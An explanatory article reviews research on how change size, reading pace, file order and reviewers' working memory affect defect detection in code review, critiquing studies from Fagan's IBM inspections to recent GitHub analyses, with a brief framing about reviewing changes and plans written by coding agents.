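# How Change Size and the Author's Description Affect Code Review, and What This Predicts for Approving AI-Written Plans

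## How code review works and how its effectiveness is measured

In code review, programmers other than the author read a change to a program before it enters the shared code base. A change is a set of edits submitted together. Reviewers see it as a diff, a display of the lines added and deleted. Teams review code to catch defects, keep the code readable and spread knowledge of the system. Google requires review, and *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports about 20,000 reviewed changes there on an average workday.

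Reviewers miss problems partly because of limited skill, but the size of the change and the author's description of it may also matter. Both questions have become more pressing with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code and run tools over many steps. An agent often writes both the change and its description, and some agents ask a person to approve a long written plan before they act. Researchers have studied a similar situation with human authors and reviewers since the 1970s.

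### From submission to approval

After finishing a bug fix, a programmer uploads the edited code with a description of what she did. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, calls this package a pull request (PR). In Gerrit, a review tool common in open-source projects, the programmer may invite reviewers, the system may appoint people who know the affected parts of the code, or people on a mailing list may volunteer (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014, *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*).

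Most code review tools show the reviewer much the same screen. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) describes CodeFlow, a tool that more than 50,000 Microsoft developers used at the time. One window shows the list of changed files, the diff of the selected file, the other reviewers' names and statuses, and every comment so far. The reviewer highlights some lines and types a comment, which opens a thread. The author replies, or edits the code and uploads a new version, and the reviewers look again. Two to four rounds are not unusual. A satisfied reviewer sets their status to "signed off".

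Who decides whether a change is merged into the shared code base depends on the tool and the team. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) lists the possible decisions as accept, reject and rework, and notes that some projects also require approval from a maintainer, the developer responsible for that part of the system. At Microsoft, each team decided how many sign-offs it wanted, but CodeFlow let authors proceed without them. Gerrit can enforce a team's approval criteria. Reviewers give the change a positive or negative score, a person or an automated test system confirms that the code works, and Gerrit merges the change once the scores meet the criteria.

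This routine descends from a more formal procedure that Fagan developed at IBM and described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). A team of about four met in a room, serving as moderator, designer, coder and tester. They prepared individually, at a planned 125 lines of code an hour for systems software, and then inspected the code together at 150. In a design inspection, the programmer who was going to write the code usually paraphrased the design aloud, covering every branch, while the others looked for errors. Sessions stopped at two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. The moderator checked every correction afterwards, and if the author had reworked more than five per cent of the material, the whole team inspected all of it again. Modern review has dropped the meeting, the roles and the set pace. Reviewers read alone, when they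 have time, and usually read only the change. A sign-off therefore doesn't show how much of the change the reviewer read.

### What the author writes

Authors can explain a change in several places, and the studies do not always distinguish between them. In an invented example, a programmer fixes a clinic's booking program that sends patients their reminder texts an hour late every summer.

The *commit message* is a note stored with the edits in the version history, where later programmers will find it. She writes, "Store reminder times in UTC. Fixes texts that go out an hour late in summer."

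The *author's description* is the text where the author explains to reviewers what the change does and why. It appears at the top of the review page. For example, an author might write, "We saved local times, but the server read them as UTC, so reminders went out an hour late after the clocks went forward. This change saves UTC and converts the old bookings. I tested it on a copy of last April's data. The change does not cover clinics abroad." The description often overlaps with the commit message, and some tools use one text for both.

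*Author preparation* means notes that the author attaches to particular parts of the change before the review starts. She writes beside the script that converts the old bookings, "Please start here. Lines 40 to 62 do the conversion, and the rest of the file only renames variables." The note is helpful, but in it she also tells reviewers which parts they can skip, before anyone else has checked the file.

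### The measures and their blind spots

The natural measure of a review is the detection rate, the share of the defects present that reviewers find. Fagan called this "error detection efficiency" in 1976 and defined it as a percentage: errors found by an inspection, divided by all errors in the product before the inspection, times 100. The total number of errors is hard to determine. Fagan's best example is a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing (tests of the separate parts) found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. The detection rate was therefore 38 out of 46, or 82%. But the 46 excludes any error that nobody triggered in those six months, so the true rate may have been lower.

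Experimenters avoid this problem by planting defects in the code themselves, known as seeded defects. If they plant ten and a reviewer finds four, the detection rate is 40%. This is the cleanest measure in the field, but the result depends on which defects the experimenters planted and how closely these resemble programmers' real mistakes. Participants often work on unfamiliar code and know that somebody is watching. False alarms do not lower the score unless the experimenters count them separately.

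Results of this sort are often reported as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers find a bug in a small change and 30 of 100 find it in a large one. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 30/70 ≈ 0.43, so the odds ratio is 3.5, but the reviewers of the small change were only twice as likely to find the bug. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare in both groups.

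Outside the laboratory nobody knows how many defects a change holds, and researchers fall back on defect density: defects found in review per 1,000 lines of code reviewed. A much-cited field study at the network-equipment maker Cisco relies on it. In one of Fagan's tables, inspectors found 4 errors in the 128 lines of one module, a density of 31, and 3 errors in the 195 lines of another, a density of 15. The first module may have been worse code. Or its inspectors may have been more careful. The relation behind the ambiguity is simple:

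density found = density present × detection rate

A low density of defects found in review can mean that the code was clean or that the review was careless. A reviewer who catches half the defects in code with 10 per thousand lines finds 5 per thousand, the same as a reviewer who catches every defect in code with 5 per thousand. Fagan wrote that a ranking of modules by density holds if the detection efficiency of the inspections is fairly constant. This condition is a serious problem for studying change size, because it is disputed whether the detection rate stays constant as changes grow.

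Another way to measure effectiveness is by how many review comments are useful. Bosu and colleagues had seven Microsoft developers rate 145 comments on their own changes, labelled 844 more themselves, and trained a classifier on both sets. The best predictor of usefulness was whether the author later edited the code within one line of the comment. In testing, the classifier mislabelled about one comment in six. They then ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects, and it classified 65.5% of them as useful.

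Usefulness, though, is the author's judgment of a comment, not a measure of defects found. In this scheme, a remark about a misspelt variable name counts as useful, just as a remark about lost data does, but a question that helps the reviewer understand the code does not. Missed defects leave no comment, so a review with two useful comments and five overlooked bugs scores 100%. Some improvements leave no comment either. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (2014) reports that 10–22% of the changes made during review had no explicit comment behind them.

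Latent bugs, the defects that pass review and come to light later, are closer to what a team cares about. Researchers infer them from a subsequent bug fix to the same code. McIntosh and colleagues used a coarser version of this measure on three open-source systems, Qt, VTK and ITK. They counted the defects fixed in each component in the six months after a release, identifying a fix by a defect number near a word such as "bug" or "fix" in the commit message. After controlling for size, complexity, earlier defects and other known influences, they estimated that components with little reviewer participation had up to five additional defects after release.

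The method counts only bugs that somebody has noticed, fixed and labelled, so heavily used code will tend to yield more bug reports than rarely used code of the same quality. The method also depends on good records. McIntosh and colleagues had to drop Android from their study because they could link only 2% of its changes to a review.

The merge decision and the delay before it are the easiest measures to collect, since every tool logs them, but they are also the least closely related to defects. A change that is merged in ten minutes may be excellent, or nobody may have read it. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier work on open-source projects that links acceptance and response time to the reviewer's workload and the author's experience. A description that gets a change merged sooner helps its author, but may not improve the code.

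### What reviewers mostly find

Most of what code reviewers report concerns maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and modify. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined nine review sessions at a company that makes engineering-design software, which produced 388 findings, and 23 reviews by groups of students, which produced 371. Mäntylä sorted the findings into maintainability defects, which the paper calls evolvability defects; functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs; and false alarms. About 75% of all findings were maintainability defects. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. At the company, a little over half of the maintainability defects were in the structure of the code, about a third were in names, comments and other documentation,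 and the rest were in layout.

The split between maintainability and functional defects depends partly on what counts as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything that the review team agreed was a departure from quality, and the students' grades depended partly on how many defects they reported. Both may have raised the share of maintainability defects. Mäntylä also classed a finding as functional when he was unsure and could not ask the programmer, which would have lowered that share. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports the same 75:25 split among over 1,400 hand-classified changes in two projects, so the pattern is probably not specific to one company and one course.

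Defect density depends on which findings count as defects. The students reviewed 23 Java classes (separate units of a program) with an average length of 188 lines. Their findings came to about 86 per thousand lines, of which about 11 were functional defects, so two researchers could publish densities nearly eight times apart for the same reviews.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) drew a harsher conclusion from practice at Microsoft, though a milder one than its title suggests: reviews "often" fail to find defects serious enough to block a change. It reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half were about maintainability. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, had already found that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than expected. Czerwonka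 and colleagues were worried about the time reviews took, since developers spent six hours a week on them and the median change waited about 24 hours for its sign-offs.

The 15% figure also seems to rest on little data. In the slides for a later talk, *Bridging Gaps between Research and Industry in Software Engineering*, Czerwonka credits it to the study by Bosu and colleagues. That study sorted the 145 comments from its seven interviews by type, and 15% of 145 is about 22 comments.

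Even if the 15% figure is right, it does not support the paper's title. A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, makes the main objection, which is that the share of comments that concern defects is not the share of defects that reviewers catch. If reviewers found every bug but also commented often on naming, only a small share of their comments would concern defects. The post adds that with four comments per review, more than half of all reviews would include one about a defect. The correct figure is 48% if such comments fall at random, but Microsoft's reviews average more than four comments. Bosu and colleagues analysed 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews there, or nearly eight per review. If 15% of those comments concern possible defects, there is more than one such comment per review on average.

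The better evidence that review finds bugs comes from Mäntylä and Lassenius's own data. Before review, the company's programmers had tried out their new features by hand, and the students had run automated unit tests on their code. The reviewers still found functional defects that this testing had missed, just under 80 in the nine company sessions and about 48 in the students' 23 classes. Fuller testing later on might have caught some of them, and nobody knows how many others the reviewers missed.

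## Defect detection in small and large changes: the field studies

The common advice to keep a change below 200 to 400 lines comes from a study at Cisco. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers in four cities reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software before it entered the shared code base. Their review tool, Code Collaborator, logged the number of lines in each review, the time people spent and the defects they recorded. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

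Smart Bear Software, which sold Code Collaborator, analysed the data. Its founder, Jason Cohen, published the results in a book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), and summarised them for AgileConnection in *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. He told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that this was a study of lightweight review "using our tool", so the company had a commercial interest in the outcome.

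### What the Cisco study measured

The tool's defect log was unreliable, so Smart Bear picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions, as Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical reading of the book's chapter on Cisco. It counted as a defect any edit that would not have happened without the review, so a better variable name counted as much as a prevented crash. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the reviews, and in the others the density was spread evenly between 10 and 130 per thousand lines.

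Cohen's article also mentions a random sample of 300, but describes it as 300 reviews with author preparation. Either that was a different sample or one of the two accounts is mistaken. According to the book, density in prepared reviews never rose above 30, so a group of such reviews could not average 32.

The study's main result is that defect density was often several times the average in reviews under 200 lines and fell sharply above that size. Cohen concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. By his totals, the mean review at Cisco was 1,280 lines long, though a few enormous uploads could account for much of that.

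He set similar limits for pace and time. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while those who read more than 450 were below average in 87% of cases. He thought a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code at all. He reasoned that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, nobody should review for more than an hour. He added that other studies also show concentration dropping after 60 to 90 minutes.

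Finally, the book says reviewers found about 15 defects per hour regardless of the size of the review. Its evidence is that 94% of reviews had a rate below 20 per hour. But that only gives an upper limit for those reviews, and 61% of reviews had a rate of zero because they found no defects. If both percentages describe the same sample, about 15% of the reviews that found any defects had a rate of 20 per hour or more. The constant rate bothered Conley for a different reason. He expected it to depend on code quality and reviewer experience.

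The study had no control group. Cohen and his co-authors acknowledged this when they compared their reviews with formal inspections, since nobody had formally inspected the MeetingPlace code. The lack of a control also affects the result on size, because nobody gave the same large change to one reviewer whole and to another in pieces. The small and large reviews therefore covered different code, written by different authors for different purposes.

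### A worked example

Cohen's figures can still show how size might matter. He expects new code to contain at least 50 defects per thousand lines. Suppose a reviewer finds at most 15 defects an hour and stops after one hour. The table shows the best result she could achieve.

| Lines in the change | Defects present | Defects found | Detection rate | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
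| 200 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50 |
| 400 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 15 |

The reviewer finishes 200 lines in 40 minutes. Her limit is 300 lines, which contain 15 defects, and any defects beyond that number go into the code base. In general, a reviewer who finds *r* defects an hour and works for *h* hours starts to miss defects at 1,000 × *r* × *h* / *d* lines, where *d* is the number of defects per thousand lines. For mature code, Cohen expects 20 to 30 defects per thousand lines. At 25, the same reviewer could handle 600 lines. A fixed limit in lines is therefore at best a rough guide, because the right limit depends on how many defects the code contains.

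The reviewer in this example never gets tired, and she misses 35 of the 50 defects in the largest change only because she stops after an hour. At the same rate, she would find all 50 in three hours and 20 minutes. Splitting the change into five parts would help if she spent 40 minutes on each, but she would still find 15 if she reviewed all five in one hour.

The example also makes the generous assumption that she finds every defect if she has enough time. People often repeat the 200 to 400 line limit with the claim that reviewers who follow it will catch 70–90% of the defects. The Cisco data cannot support any such percentage, because nobody knew how many defects the MeetingPlace code contained.

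### Size as the divisor

Cohen used defect density to measure how effective a review was. He argued that when two reviewers read the same code, the one who finds more defects is more effective, and that dividing by the number of lines extends the comparison to reviews of different sizes. The extension works only if small and large changes have the same number of defects per line before review. The chart also plots defects divided by lines against lines, so size appears on both axes, and defect density can seem to fall as changes get larger even if reviewers are just as careful with them.

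Suppose that reviewers find an average of 32 defects per thousand lines at every change size, and that the defects are scattered at random. A ten-line change then yields 0.32 defects on average. About 73% of ten-line changes yield none, and the rest have at least one defect in ten lines, or 100 per thousand. A 1,000-line change yields about 32 defects, and rarely fewer than 21 or more than 43. The chart would therefore have a scatter of very high points on the left and none on the right, even though the average density is the same at every size. Small reviews would also fit the description "often several times the average." The 61% of reviews without defects would fit too if many of them were tiny, but Conley notes that the chapter does not give their sizes.

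The average itself can also fall even if reviewers are just as careful. Some findings concern the change as a whole, such as a missing test or a badly chosen approach. If every review produces one of these, plus 20 findings per thousand lines, a 100-line change has three findings and a density of 30, while a 1,000-line change has 21 findings and a density of 21. Large changes may also contain more code that a program generated or that the author only moved or renamed, which may have fewer defects per line.

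None of this means that Cisco's reviewers were as thorough with large changes as with small ones. They may well have been worse, and Cohen's explanation is sensible: a reviewer who doesn't want to spend weeks on a review will do a less thorough job on each file. But his explanation fits awkwardly with another of the study's findings. According to Conley, the data showed no discernible correlation between the amount of code and the speed at which reviewers read it. The three quantities are related:

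defects per line = defects per hour ÷ lines per hour

If reviewers found a constant number of defects per hour and read large changes no faster than small ones, defect density could not have fallen with size. At least one of these three findings must be only roughly true. It is most likely the constant hourly rate, since Cohen reports higher rates in reviews of under 150 lines. Scatter among tiny reviews may explain some of those higher rates.

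The share of found defects that come from small changes would be no better as evidence. Suppose a team submits 900 changes of 100 lines and ten changes of 1,000 lines. All the code has 20 defects per thousand lines, and reviewers catch half of them whatever the size of the change. They find 900 defects in the small changes and 100 in the large ones. Small changes account for 90% of the defects found, but only because 90% of the code is in them. To compare detection rates, the team would also need to know how many defects reviewers missed in each size band.

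### Reading speed

The Cisco result on pace has the same weakness. If reviewers find about 15 defects an hour however fast they read, the number of defects found per line must fall as pace rises. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 469 lines an hour matches the study's average density of 32 defects per thousand lines, and anyone faster falls below it. That pace is close to the boundary of 400 to 450 lines an hour that Cohen presents as a finding about how fast people can review.

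There is better evidence that slow reading helps. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written by programmers following the Personal Software Process, a training method in which people record their own working time and defects. The study measured the share of defects that a review removed, which is much closer to a detection rate than density is. Like Fagan's percentages, this share leaves out defects that nobody ever found.

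Review pace significantly affected the share of defects found, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for programmer ability and other features of the process. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews. That limit is half of what Cohen allows and not far above the 150 lines an hour that Fagan planned for inspections at IBM. A 1,000-line change would need at least five hours of review at this pace.

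However, these programmers were reviewing their own work. They already knew what the code was supposed to do, which a colleague would have to find out, but they were also likely to repeat the misunderstanding that had caused a defect. Nobody assigned the pace at random, either. A programmer who reads slowly may also be careful in other ways, and a statistical adjustment for ability removes only part of that difference.

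The study tested pace rather than size, and the two are connected only if people hurry through large changes. They may hurry through small ones as well. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), an earlier dissertation based on classroom and project data, found that people could carry out peer reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended rate. It also found that program size significantly affected software quality, which is a further reason to doubt that small and large changes start out with the same density of defects.

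### Useful comments at Microsoft

Bosu and colleagues also examined size in their 1.5 million review comments, and found that the share of useful comments in a review dropped as the number of files in the change grew. The decline is modest, since their chart's scale runs from about 60% to 70% for changes of up to 40 files. Czerwonka and colleagues say it becomes noticeable at 20 files. Most changes in Cohen's recommended range of 200 to 400 lines presumably touch far fewer than 20 files.

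Bosu and colleagues suggest that reviewers skim large changes, which leads them to raise false alarms and ask the author more questions. Developers had told them that reviewing many files thoroughly takes more time and effort. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison did not adjust for other factors that vary with the number of files, and their other results suggest two possible ones.

Comment usefulness also varies with how well the reviewer knows the code. When reviewers commented on a file they had never reviewed before, 32–37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65–71% when they had reviewed it at least once. This gap is several times larger than the gap associated with change size. A change with 30 files is more likely to include an unfamiliar one than a change with three, so a smaller share of comments on large changes could be useful even if reviewers read every line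 with the same care.

The other factor is the type of file. About 70% of the comments on source code were useful, compared with 65% of those on build files, which tell the computer how to assemble the program. For make files, a common type of build file, the share was 53%. If larger changes include more build files, a smaller share of their comments will be useful even if size itself has no effect.

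Even without these complications, the share of useful comments can fall while the amount of useful feedback rises. A reviewer might leave four useful comments out of five on a small change and 12 out of 20 on a large one. The share falls from 80% to 60%, but the author gets three times as many useful comments. Neither percentage accounts for the defects the reviewer missed.

### Size norms at Google

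Small changes are routine at Google. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change there modified 24 lines and that about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Under Google's public guidance for authors, 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change, 1,000 lines is usually too large, and a reviewer may reject a change for its size alone. Under the same guidance, a 200-line change may be fine in one file but too large if it is spread across 50.

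Google's practice shows that a very large company can work in small changes. It is weaker evidence that small changes help reviewers find defects, because Sadowski and colleagues did not compare the defects that reviewers missed in small and large changes. Small changes have other benefits that could justify the norm even if they had no effect on detection. Reviewers can find half an hour for a short review more easily than half a day for a long one, and an author whose approach is wrong has less work to throw away.

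### Bugs that surface later

The largest recent study of size looks at what reviewers may have missed, and its results do not support a simple preference for small changes. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) collected 330,343 reviewed and merged PRs from 182 open-source GitHub projects and checked whether each file later needed a bug fix. They left out PRs that changed only one file because they were mainly studying the order in which reviewers see files.

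PRs of about ten files had the lowest rate of latent bugs. At exactly ten, 35.1% of the files counted as having a latent bug, compared with over 60% in PRs of two or three files and over 59% in PRs of more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small PRs give reviewers too little context to judge a change, while very large ones require them to divide their attention among too many files. They do not recommend ten files as a target.

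The significance of this finding depends on what counted as a latent bug. Rahman and colleagues looked up the next PR that changed the same file. If a commit in that PR changed the file and its message contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail", they labelled the file as buggy and assumed the earlier review had missed the defect. By this test, 57.49% of the files had a latent bug.

A rate that high suggests that the test picks up a lot besides missed defects. The later commit may repair a different part of the file, or a bug that predates the earlier PR. It may also come years later, after changes elsewhere in the system have broken code that used to be correct. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 384 commits and agreed with over 96% of the labels, but they were checking whether a commit was a bug fix, not whether an earlier reviewer could have prevented the bug. Rahman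 and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish the ground truth.

The 57.49% also applies only to files that somebody changed again. The sample has 99,425 PRs with ten or more files, 60,964 with six to nine and 169,954 with two to five, or at least 1.7 million file changes in total. The analysis covers 756,814 of them. If the rest were left out because nobody changed those files again, counting them as clean would lower the rate to 26% at most. It could also change the comparison between sizes, because a large PR that renames something across the whole system touches many files that people may not edit again for years.

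The high rate in small PRs could have other explanations. Programmers often fix an urgent bug with a small change, find that it wasn't enough, and fix the same file again the next day. The files in that first small PR would all count as buggy, even if a reviewer couldn't realistically have known that more work was needed. Rahman and colleagues also compared the raw rates without adjusting for the project or the purpose of the PR. They found similar results for program code alone, but a few projects with unusual habits could still account for some of the dip at ten files. The overall association between size and latent bugs was weak (Cramér's V was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1).

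In the same study, reviewers were less likely to comment on any given file as PRs grew. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%. The effect compounds, so ten more files lower the odds by about 60%. If half of the files in a small PR receive a comment, about 29% would in a PR with ten more files.

Reviewers may be running out of attention, but the divisor problem applies here too. If a PR has 11 files and the reviewer comments on one, the odds that a given file has a comment are 1 to 10. Adding a file that needs no comment changes the odds to 1 to 11, a drop of 9%. A reviewer who read all 12 files with perfect care would therefore produce almost exactly the decline that Rahman and colleagues measured.

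Comments poorly predicted later bugs. Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than files that didn't. Reviewers may have sensed which files were risky without finding the bugs, or commented on something else, such as style.

Rahman and colleagues also found that files further down the list had slightly more latent bugs, with a rate of 56.7% for the first file and 61.5% for the thirtieth. GitHub lists files alphabetically by default, so the increase could mean that reviewers lose concentration as they go down the list, but most of it may come from the size of the PR. Only PRs with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, and PRs with more than 20 files had a rate above 59% overall. To separate the two effects, researchers need to show the same files to different reviewers in different orders.

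## Why reviewers miss more in large changes: experiments on memory, order and splitting

The field studies could not measure how many defects reviewers missed. Experimenters can measure this by planting the defects themselves, and they can also test why size might matter. A large change may require reviewers to keep more in mind than they can manage, or they may lose concentration as they work down the list of files. Large changes may also tend to mix unrelated edits, which would be easier to review separately.

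### One small change and two large ones

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small change and two large ones in a web browser. The changes came from jEdit, an open-source text editor to which none of the participants had contributed. The small change lets users rearrange the columns in jEdit's file browser. Of the large changes, change A moves file operations to a newer system for background tasks, and change B lets users combine two kinds of text search. The original code contained three defects, and the experimenters added 19 more. They asked participants to report only faults in how the program works, not style problems.

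Six of the 22 defects were delocalised, which means that a reviewer has to relate separate parts of the code to see them. The small change has one of these. It defines a procedure for recording that a column has moved, and the procedure expects the old position first and the new position second:

`columnMoved(int from, int to)`

In another file, the program calls this procedure when a user moves a column:

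`columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex())`

The call supplies the new position first. Each line looks reasonable on its own, and only someone who compares the two can see the mistake. Suppose the columns are A, B and C, and the program must record A's move from first place to third. The record should become B, C, A. Because the call swaps the positions, the procedure moves the third column to first place instead, and the record becomes C, A, B. If a column moves by only one place, both versions give the same result, so a quick test with two neighbouring columns would not reveal the problem.

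The other two defects in the small change are mistakes in how the procedure checks the positions it receives. A reviewer can find them without looking at any other code.

The table shows how the participants did. The rates for delocalised and other defects follow from the average numbers that Baum and colleagues report.

| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
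| Separate parts | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Average review time | 8 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Detection rate, all defects | 59% of 3 | 35% of 9 | 35% of 10 |
| Detection rate, delocalised defects | 76% of 1 | 35% of 2 | 21% of 3 |
| Detection rate, other defects | 50% of 2 | 35% of 7 | 41% of 7 |

Participants also found fewer defects per hour in the large changes (9.5) than in the small one (15.7), which counts against Cohen's claim that the hourly rate is the same at every size.

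Baum and colleagues put two more swaps of the same kind into change A, so that they could compare how often reviewers found the same type of defect in a small change and a large one. In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants found the swap. Of the 25 who reviewed change A straight afterwards, nine found one of its swaps and eight found the other. Nobody in that group who had missed the swap in the small change found either swap in change A.

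This is much stronger evidence than the Cisco chart, because the same people looked for the same kind of mistake in changes of both sizes. It still doesn't isolate size, because the small change always came first and participants may have been more tired or bored by the time they reached the large ones. They spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and only 21 on their second. But those who saw change A last found its swaps about as often as those who saw it earlier (ten and eight out of 25), so fatigue probably explains little of the drop.

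Complexity is harder to rule out. Change B has fewer than half the lines of change A, but more separate parts and more complicated logic. Reviewers found 35% of the defects in each. If only the number of lines mattered, they should have done better on B. Baum and colleagues treat size and complexity as a single factor, because larger changes are usually more complex, and wonder whether they happened to choose two changes of similar difficulty.

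The changes also differed in defect density. The small change had three defects in 31 lines, or 97 per thousand lines, compared with 18 per thousand in change A and 43 in change B. A reviewer who has found two defects in a short procedure has good reason to suspect a third.

Finally, participants reviewed the large changes faster. Their average times imply about 220 lines an hour for the small change, 520 for B and over 1,200 for A. Much of A was code the author had only moved, which reviewers can reasonably read quickly. Still, haste may explain some of the apparent effect of size. Baum and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the large changes overloaded participants or whether participants chose to put in less effort than the task needed.

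### Working memory

Working memory holds information briefly while a person uses it, for example remembering the order of two positions while looking for the line that supplies them. To measure its capacity, Baum and colleagues showed participants a series of letters, with a simple sum to solve after each one, and then asked them to recall the letters. The 45 people who took the test scored an average of 42 out of 50.

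People with higher memory scores tended to find more delocalised defects. The rank correlation was 0.24, which in a sample without ties would mean that the person with the better memory found more of these defects in about 62% of pairs of people. For all other defects, the correlation was practically zero (−0.01). This makes sense, since a reviewer can check a single procedure without remembering anything from another file.

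Memory was far from decisive, even for delocalised defects. Some participants with excellent memory scores found very few of them, although hardly anyone with a low score found many. The number found correlated more strongly with time spent on the reviews (0.44) than with memory. These times were not assigned, and neither were the reading speeds that Kemerer and Paulk analysed, so the correlation may not be causal.

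These results don't establish that large changes go badly *because* they overload working memory. If overload were the cause, the performance of people with low working memory scores should have dropped the most between the small change and the large ones. Baum and colleagues tested for this difference and found nothing close to statistical significance. The test had limited power, with 45 people, six delocalised defects and many scores near the maximum. The volunteers also scored higher than the experimenters expected from earlier research, so an ordinary team might include more people who struggle.

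The detection rates in the table offer some indirect support for the memory explanation. The rate for delocalised defects fell from 76% in the small change to an average of 27% in the large ones, while the rate for other defects fell only from 50% to 38%. But the 76% comes from a single defect, in a change so short that the procedure and the call were close together on the page. Another delocalised defect might have been harder to find there.

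### The order of the files

If reviewers have trouble relating distant parts of a change, a review tool could move related parts closer together. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli proposed a theory of reading order based on this idea in 2017. In their theory, the tool should group related parts as closely as possible and provide information before the reader needs it, but grouping takes priority when the two rules conflict. Two parts are as close as possible when both are visible on the screen. The tool should also treat closely related parts as one block when it arranges the rest, use rules that reviewers can understand, and make the groups obvious.

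For example, if a change has parts *a*, *b* and *c*, and only *a* and *b* are related, the orders *a, b, c* and *c, a, b* are both better than *a, c, b*, which puts the unrelated part between the two related ones. The theory does not predict which of the two good orders is better.

Baum and colleagues tested the theory by showing participants the large changes in some of the best and worst orders it allows. When both orders kept each file in one piece, the 18 participants in that group found a median of 8.7 defects an hour in the better order and 5.5 in the worse one. A difference that large could easily arise by chance in so small a group (p = 0.11). When the orders could scatter the parts of a file, the median was again higher for the better order, but the mean was slightly higher for the worse one. The result is inconclusive, because the experimenters had calculated that they needed at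 least 60 participants and had only 50, split into three groups. Still, 26 participants thought the change in the worse order was more complicated, while 13 thought the opposite.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested the simpler idea that reviewers pay less attention to files further down the list. They began with 219,476 PRs from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Files near the top of the alphabetical list received more comments. The association persisted after they controlled for lines edited, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test, since tests attract fewer comments and often come late in the alphabet. Under their model, the odds of receiving any comment in a five-file PR are roughly a quarter lower for the last file than for the first.

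Only 26,685 of the PRs (12%) had any review comments, and the field studies found that comments are a poor guide to missed defects. A reviewer might also point out a recurring problem only in the first file where it occurs and expect the author to fix it everywhere. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 PRs for such comments and found them in only eight.

They then ran an experiment, since the GitHub data could not substitute for one. They wrote a change of five similar files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one defect in the first file and another in the last. For roughly half of the participants, they renamed the files so that the two defective ones swapped positions. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment online, 106 completed it and met the conditions for inclusion.

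One defect was in code that calculates customer discounts. The documentation specifies a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code applies no discount at level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last.

Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds of finding the defect in the last file, which is correct but easy to misread as "64% less likely". When the file came first, 34 reviewers found the defect and 22 missed it (odds of 1.55). When it came last, 18 found it and 32 missed it (odds of 0.56, which is 64% lower). The detection rate fell from 61% to 36%, so reviewers were 41% less likely to find the defect.

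Rahman and colleagues repeat the confusion when they write that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely to be detected". The correct increase for the discount defect is 69%, so their figure is close by coincidence. They also leave out the other defect, for which position had no clear effect.

That defect was in code that calculates shipping costs. Each country has its own multiplier, but the entry for the UK lacks the "break" instruction that should end it, so the program continues to the default entry and also doubles the cost. This time 26 of 50 reviewers (52%) found the defect when its file came first, and 24 of 56 (43%) found it when its file came last. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

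Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the discount defect takes more mental effort to find than the missing "break", because a reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that they disagree. A missing "break" is a familiar pattern that an experienced programmer can spot without understanding the rest of the code. One participant said they look for it in every such list because they had missed it in the past.

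The difference between the two defects may not be real, though the explanation for it is sensible. The odds of finding the shipping defect were 1.44 times as high when its file came first, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, of about 0.7 to 3.1. That range includes the discount defect's odds ratio of 2.75. The experiment therefore shows a clear effect of position for the discount defect but leaves open whether position also matters for the shipping defect.

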